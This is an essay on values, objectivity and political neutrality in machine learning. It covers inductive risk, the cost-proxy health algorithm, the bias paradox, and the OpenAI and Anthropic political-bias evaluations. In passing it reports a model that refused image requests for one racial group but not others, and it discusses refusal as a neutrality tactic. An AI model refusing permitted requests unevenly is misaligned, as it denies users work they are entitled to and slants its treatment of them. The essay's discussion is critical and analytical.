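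This seems a good reply to the argument from underdetermination. If the evidence leaves a gap, something else must fill it, but that need not be a social value. In *Theory choice, non-epistemic values, and machine learning*, Ravit Dotan uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that social values must fill the gap. Sterkenburg similarly replies that an engineer can fill it with assumptions about the problem that she believes are accurate.

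Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that non-epistemic judgements always enter in practice. In a 2024 abstract, Sterkenburg argued only that underdetermination does not make algorithms value-laden. The revised version of December 2025 supports the conclusion that algorithms are value-laden, but bases it on how engineers work. For example, the obvious way to measure the postcode program's errors is to count the digits it gets wrong. Its designers used squared error instead, because their training method needed a measure that changes smoothly with the parameters. Such choices may be sensible, but they do not follow from the aim of finding the truth.

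Sterkenburg leaves open whether mathematical convenience belongs in the same category as moral and social values. Brown thinks that such practical considerations are value judgements, and no easier to reconcile with the ideal than moral and social values are. Even a choice made for convenience can affect what a program is good for. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, and three patients who look identical in its records stayed for 1, 2 and 9 days. The best prediction for them is the average, 4 days, if training minimises squared error, but the middle value, 2 days, if it minimises the size of the error without squaring it. A manager adding up the beds needed for many patients should use the average, but a patient who wants to know how long people like her usually stay may find the middle value more helpful.

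Sterkenburg also concedes that it may be impossible to separate the design of an algorithm from decisions about the problem it is meant to solve, since the measure of error is part of both. If the two cannot be separated, social and ethical concerns about the problem will plausibly affect the algorithm too.

### How sure is sure enough

Sterkenburg does not examine the argument from inductive risk, which Brown considers arguably the strongest objection to the value-free ideal. Inductive risk is the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion and causing practical harm as a result. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observed that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug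 does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Johnson applies the argument to programs that recognise human shapes. An accuracy of 70% might be acceptable in a program that switches on office lights when someone walks in, but not in one that stops a car from hitting pedestrians.

The costs of the two kinds of mistake determine how high the probability must be before one should act. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and a doctor must decide whether to treat it. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs 1 unit of harm. Failing to treat a sick patient is a missed case and costs 9. The expected costs are

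treating: (1 − p) × 1

not treating: p × 9

Treating has the lower expected cost when 1 − p is less than 9p, which means when p is greater than 10%. In general,

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

The person who tested positive in the first section had an 8.33% chance of having the condition. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this chance is too low to justify treatment. If a missed case is twelve times as bad, the threshold for treatment falls to 1/13, or about 7.7%, and the doctor should treat, even though the evidence is the same. Medical research can establish how much harm each mistake does to a patient's health, but people still have to judge how many needless treatments are worth accepting to prevent one missed illness.

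A developer who uses the familiar 50% threshold is still making this judgement, because by the formula above, that threshold is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Johnson sees the same kind of disagreement in the COMPAS dispute. People who want equal false-positive rates are partly arguing that it is especially harmful to rate Black defendants as high-risk by mistake. Sterkenburg instead treats such fairness criteria as part of the goal that developers set for a program, not as assumptions that help it draw conclusions. On his account, values still affect the program through developers' decisions about what counts as success.

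### The same slides, three counts of tumours

Inductive risk can affect data before anyone accepts a conclusion. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), gives the example of research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given different doses over two years. Regulators relied heavily on its counts of liver tumours in the female rats.

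Pathologists examined the same slides twice more, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and the counts changed each time. In the last evaluation, in 1990, seven experts could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then set limits that are too loose. Classifying them all as cancer will make the chemical look more dangerous than it is, and companies may pay for unnecessary precautions. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help spread such errors evenly across the groups, but this was not fully possible here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

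Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of such mistakes. But she does not allow them to treat a value as evidence, which would be wishful thinking rather than a response to inductive risk. A pathologist's wish to protect the public may be a reason to demand stronger evidence before calling a growth harmless, but it does not make the growth more likely to be cancer.

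The labels used in machine learning often come from judgements like these. If developers trained a program on slides labelled by one group of pathologists, it would learn that group's policy on borderline cases, even if the developers did not know there was a policy. Testing the program on more slides labelled by the same group would not reveal the problem.

Statistical tests involve a similar choice. If toxicologists demand a larger difference between dosed and undosed rats before they blame the chemical, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. They could reduce both kinds of error by studying more animals, but Douglas says a two-year study with just 200 rats costs about $3 million.

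### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered Rudner by denying that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. If a batch of polio vaccine has a 99.9% probability of being safe, a vet might reasonably give it to a pet monkey, while a doctor might refuse to give it to a child. A scientist who reports the probability lets each of them apply a suitable threshold, whereas declaring the vaccine safe or unsafe would give one of them the wrong answer.

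A defender of COMPAS could say the same about its risk scores. A judge may use a score to decide whom to detain or who should get help to avoid reoffending, and the two uses call for different thresholds. On this view, the judge, rather than the program, is responsible for weighing the mistakes.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, and some later defenders of the ideal argue that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. This may be right about a person's private confidence, but publishing a number is an act with consequences. Two reasonable models might put the same patient's risk at 8% and 12%, and if doctors treat everyone above 10%, the choice of model determines whether that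 patient is treated. Developers also still have to decide how much checking is enough before they release a model.

Earlier decisions also cause difficulty. The pathologists could have reported borderline growths as borderline instead of forcing them into two categories, but they would still have had to decide which growths were borderline. Brown argues that such decisions in research are too numerous and complicated for scientists to pass them all on to the people who use their results.

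Steele (2012) argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. An adviser who qualifies every statement will rarely be wrong but may be of little use to a minister who has to act soon. Brown points out that deciding how much certainty to trade for usefulness depends on values.

Johnson's own reply is that even if a program could calculate probabilities without relying on values, most programs in use go on to classify, rank or filter. A spam filter that only gave each email a probability of being spam would leave the sorting to its user. When a person does make the final decision, the score may still influence it, as Johnson says research on judges has found.

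Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. For instance, it needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present laws without giving their probabilities. He still rejected Rudner's view that scientists accept hypotheses.

His proposal is still good advice for some programs. If a program's probabilities are well calibrated, a doctor and a vet can use the same ones with different thresholds, and others can see and criticise the thresholds they chose. This stops the developer from imposing one view of how serious each kind of error is on everyone, though it does not make the program value-free. Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that the value-free ideal is untenable, although new defences of it still appear. Rejecting the ideal leaves open which values should influence science, and at what point.

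### Choosing what to predict

Before developers can choose a threshold or a learning rule, they have to decide what the program should predict. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter. They examined a commercial program that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with complex medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

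*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients had better access to health care, and so tended to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients. The program used cost as a proxy for need, which may have seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more to treat. As a result, it was less likely to select a Black patient than a white patient with the same needs.

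More accurate predictions would not have solved this problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive care costing $10,000 and the other, who struggles to get appointments, will receive care costing $6,000. A program that selects everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will leave out the second patient, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the real program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

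Obermeyer's team also estimated that if Black and white patients with the same risk score had been equally ill, the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats. The estimate assumes that the whole gap in health disappears, which a better choice of target alone might not achieve. The study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so other versions may have behaved differently. The team later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

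This case is compatible with the value-free ideal as its defenders state it, because they allow values to influence the choice of problem. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (Nyrup, 2022) similarly treats problem formulation and inductive risk as separate sources of values. But the case shows that the ideal would achieve little on its own. After the problem was chosen, an engineer could make every decision purely for accuracy and simplicity, and the program would still pass over Black patients who needed help.

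The original choice to use cost was partly an ordinary measurement mistake. Health systems wanted to find patients with great needs, and cost measured need poorly. Someone with no views about racial justice could have discovered this by comparing the program's scores with patients' health. Counting each patient's active chronic conditions, for example, would measure need more directly.

The patients with the most conditions are not always the ones whom extra care would help most. Someone with a single badly managed illness may gain more from it than someone with five illnesses that doctors can do little about. If only one place is left, the health system has to decide whether to give it to the sicker patient or to the one who would benefit more, and it cannot settle that by collecting better data about their health.

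## Objectivity and neutrality as aims for AI design

Managers of a health system that has to choose between the sicker patient and the one who would benefit more might want an objective program to decide. Whether they could have one depends on what they mean by "objective", which can describe answers that fit the facts, judgement from no particular standpoint, rules that leave no room for personal discretion, or conclusions that have survived criticism from many sides. Programs can come much closer to some of these than to others, and the companies and governments that now ask for neutral AI do not all want the same kind of objectivity.

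### Four meanings of "objective"

In the plainest sense, an answer is objective if it is true. Programs can achieve this when a question has a right answer, as the best current models do on base-rate problems that supply all the numbers. But an accurate answer can still steer people. For example, GPT-4's advice on a lung operation depended on whether the prompt gave survival or death figures. Both descriptions were accurate, so accuracy alone could not determine which one to use.

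A more demanding ideal is usually called "the view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. For Nagel, a view is more objective the less it depends on its holder's make-up and position. Allowing for haze when judging a distance by eye makes the judgment a little more objective, and measuring the distance as a surveyor does makes it more objective still. No learning system can fully reach this ideal, because it needs assumptions that suit some environments better than others. A language model also learns from text that particular people wrote in particular places.

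The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the nineteenth-century ideal of recording nature without letting the observer's judgement interfere. One of their examples is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years drew splashes of liquid as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, they turned out to be irregular.

Programs are good at this kind of objectivity. A fixed scoring rule gives the same result on Monday morning and on Friday afternoon, and it has no friends among the applicants. But the screening program at St George's Hospital Medical School also applied its rule consistently, and the rule discriminated against women. Developers use discretion when they choose a rule, and a consistent program repeats their choice in every case. (Language models are less consistent, since their answers can change with the format of a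 question.)

Antony describes a popular mixture of these ideas as "Dragnet objectivity", after a television detective who asked witnesses for just the facts. It requires people to base their opinions strictly on the evidence and to keep out their emotions and desires. Johnson thinks people understandably credit programs with it, since programs learn from data and have no emotional interest in the result. However, underdetermination makes Dragnet objectivity impossible. Even someone who updates every belief by Bayes' rule needs the rule as well as the facts.

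Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. She considers a scientific community more objective if it has places to publish criticism, responds to that criticism, shares some standards, and does not dismiss critics because of who they are. Sandra Harding argues for "strong objectivity", in which researchers also examine their own assumptions as critically as the things they study, starting from the lives of people whom the dominant view overlooks.

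A program cannot be objective in this sense by itself, but its developers can make criticism easier or harder. Obermeyer's team compared a health program's scores with patients' actual health and discovered that the program was passing over Black patients. If the scores had been secret, the program would have been just as accurate, but outsiders could not have found the fault.

### The bias paradox

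When women entered universities in larger numbers in the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that male dominance had distorted many fields. One response was to discard Aristotle's and Kant's contemptuous remarks about women and keep the rest of their philosophy. Many feminist philosophers thought the ideal of objectivity itself was part of the problem. They argued that everyone's knowledge is limited by their circumstances, and that philosophers who claimed to have overcome these limits were claiming undeserved authority for their own perspective.

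Antony points out that this criticism undermines the original complaint. If nobody can be impartial, and it is wrong even to treat impartiality as an ideal, it is hard to explain what was wrong with the men's partiality. They could be criticised for not admitting that they had a point of view, but not for having a distorted one. Antony calls this the bias paradox. Anyone who accepts that every learning program has biases but still objects to the program that rejected Mary faces the same problem.

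Antony's early answer was to judge a bias by whether it tends to lead to the truth. By this test, assuming that light comes from above is a good bias because it is usually correct, and anchoring on a random number is a bad one. This resolves the paradox, because a critic needs a norm that the bias violates but can still be biased. Similarly, a thermometer that is off by half a degree can still be used to show that another is off by two degrees.

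We can check a bias against the truth only by relying on other biases, but these need not include the one we are checking. For example, measuring how much Ambien remains in women's blood depends on assumptions about chemistry, but not on the assumption that women's bodies work like men's. This kind of check is more seriously limited when the biases concern values. If one official always favours the sickest patient and another always favours the patient who would benefit most, no measurement could show that either tendency is closer to the truth.

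In the 2022 lecture, Antony treats objectivity as disinterest, meaning that inquirers do not care how the inquiry turns out. In one of her examples, Ohio's secretary of state had authority over election policy in 2004 while also serving as honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign. Since most people do have interests, Antony proposes ensuring that no group with a common interest controls research or the news. This resembles Longino's view, except that Antony wants diversity of interests rather than beliefs.

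However, people with different interests can still share the same beliefs. Rival drug companies want different drugs to succeed, but they might all test mainly on men, and then only someone with a different belief about women's bodies would notice the mistake.

Disinterest is also too easy a test for a machine, because a program can have no stake in its answer and still be biased. A program anchored by a random number, for example, would have nothing to gain from its error. The test is more useful for the people who build a system. A company, for instance, has an interest in what its chatbot tells users about the company. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, addresses this with an example that requires the model to write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one.

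### Whether to approach an ideal that nobody can reach

An ideal can be worth pursuing even if it is unreachable, as when a hospital tries to prevent every infection. People can also use such an ideal to rank the available options. For example, a walker can tell which of two maps is more accurate even though neither is perfect.

The comparison with infections has a weakness. Preventing one infection rarely causes another, but removing one bias can increase a model's error when it was offsetting another. Suppose a model estimates how long a building project will take, and the true answer is 20 weeks. Anchoring on a large, irrelevant number in the prompt raises its estimate by 6 weeks, and optimism lowers it by 5, so it answers 21. If the developers remove only the anchoring, it will answer 15, and its error will grow from 1 week to 5.

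Economists know a general form of this problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. If one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the other conditions may make the outcome worse.

In this example, removing only one of the two biases makes the model less accurate. A model with both biases is 1 week out, a model with just one is 5 or 6 weeks out, and a model with neither is best. Truth is still a sound aim, since judging the models by their closeness to it ranks them correctly, but counting biases is not a reliable way to measure progress towards it.

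It would also be unwise to rely on the two biases cancelling out, because they do so only when the number in the prompt is high. If a low number lowers the estimate by 6 weeks, the model will answer 9 weeks, which is 11 too low. When high and low numbers are equally common, its average error is 6 weeks. Without anchoring, it would always be 5 weeks too low, which is slightly better on average and much easier to correct, because the developers could add 5 weeks to every estimate.

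Errors about different people do not cancel out. If a hiring tool scores one applicant 6 points too high and another 5 points too low, its average error is only half a point, but the gap between the two applicants is wrong by 11.

Developers who reduce one bias should therefore measure the total error again. For example, Jhang's change of answer scale nearly stopped models from repeating numbers in the prompt but made their answers less accurate.

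### Political neutrality and its approximations

Companies and governments ask for political neutrality more explicitly than for any other form of objectivity. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) defines it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no system can fully achieve it. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.

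Some of these reasons are better than others. A chatbot can explain three positions on immigration without adopting the middle one. Silence may well help the stronger side, but equal treatment is possible even when its effects are unequal. The point about tolerance is harder to answer, because someone who thinks a view does not deserve a hearing will not regard an answer as neutral if it gives that view a hearing.

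Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is not yet technically achievable. Training data and human raters have slants, and a model's answers vary, so it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. On Kelly's account, random variation of this kind would not count as bias, but it could still mislead a user who sees only one answer.

They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, and compare eight ways of doing so by five standards: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and users' control over what they can find out.

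| Method | What it involves | Standards it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A label describes the bias in each answer | Safety, fairness |
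| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whatever it knows about the user | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A description of the model states its overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can use many models that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

No method meets all five standards, and some failures are subtle. Suppose a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by stating that schools now get 30%. The user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. If the model presents all reasonable views instead, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer may make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one.

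Uniform neutrality does best in the comparison, but it requires only consistency, so a model that gave everyone the same one-sided defence of a tax cut would meet the definition. Neutrality through diversity is closest to Longino's sense of objectivity because it depends on the whole range of available models, though it would do little for people who use only one.

### Tests of even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why the army is not making the border safer.

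Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalised dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

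OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about subjects like recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If only one answer in a thousand were about politics, almost 10% of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

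Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI discusses objectivity but never defines bias. The five penalties serve as a working definition, but four concern the model's manner or its willingness to answer, and only the one about coverage concerns the content. An answer could be courteous, balanced and false and still score well, so the test measures impartial conduct much better than truth.

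A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

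Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The ranking is not entirely fair because the Claude models ran with standing instructions that included being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores illustrate the method better than they describe current products.

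Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. This makes crude favouritism unlikely. But two models that learned from similar text may agree because they miss the same things, so the higher agreement does not show that they are better judges than people.

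Like the anchoring tests, paired prompts do not require researchers to know the right answer, but they assume that the two answers should match. Suppose nine out of ten studies find that a policing policy reduced crime, and a user asks for the evidence on each side. An accurate model would offer much stronger evidence for one side, and would score lower as a result. Anthropic wants Claude to be both even-handed and accurate. These aims can conflict, and this test measures only even-handedness.

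A different approach is to ask the public. Harrison (2025) reports a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Agreement between the parties is better evidence of a slant than a complaint from one, because people with opposite norms would normally see opposite slants. But it is still evidence about perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts favour one side. The study also found that prompts could move many models towards a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

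### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, the US government made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and does not apply to models on the private market.

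The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* lists failures that prompted the order. One model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. Another said that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Paired prompts can detect asymmetries like the first. The second answer is also wrong under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, which gives a plain "yes" as the right answer when a user asks whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear war.

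Truth-seeking is objectivity in the plainest sense, since Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that it means prioritising things like historical accuracy. The neutrality principle is closer to Antony's disinterest, because it concerns what developers intend. It is therefore a poor fit for how models acquire most of their biases, since a model can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone intending it. But a developer who notices the slant and corrects it is changing the model's political outputs on purpose, which a critic could call encoding a judgement.

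AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reports the concern that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots, and compares the order to China's state-driven approach. Antony's account helps to explain this concern, because the order gives every company that wants federal contracts a reason to satisfy the same customer, a government with political views of its own. The ban on partisan judgements covers both political directions, but Trump described the target as "woke Marxist lunacy", which refers to only one. The danger is smaller if companies sell agencies a separate version and leave their public chatbots unchanged.

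The guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued for agencies in December 2025 relies largely on vendor documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. These measures come closer to Longino's sense of objectivity because they give other people material to criticise and a way to submit their criticism.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine their training and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take suitable steps against any they find. The Act therefore requires these developers to reduce bias but not to make their models neutral, and they can do so without defining an unbiased system.

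Article 10 also lets developers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find and correct these biases if no other data would be enough. Without that permission, a developer might not be able to discover that a tool treats ethnic groups differently. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for systems like hiring tools.

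### Objectivity as a default

OpenAI's Model Spec treats objectivity as a default that people can change. The October 2025 version gives different rules for different kinds of question. If asked whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. If asked whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that slavery is wrong. The last rule takes a moral standpoint, so the Spec does not aim for a model with no standpoint at all.

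It also treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, because refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Fisher and colleagues make the same point about inaction but still count refusal as one way to approximate neutrality.

For topics with several perspectives, the model should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict when many people hold a view that has little evidence behind it. If the model follows acceptance, it will give that view much more space than the evidence supports, which is fairer to the people who hold it but less true to the facts.

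OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the model's stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it.

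Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a related rule about decisions. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. OpenAI is less concerned here with whether the model's judgement is correct than with whose judgement should count, so even a model that predicted people's considered choices perfectly would have to leave those choices to them.

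Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. A default also protects only people who know when it applies. In an example from the 2025 version, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The model answers "No" and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. It generally allows such changes in other companies' products, but not where people expect objectivity, as in ChatGPT itself.
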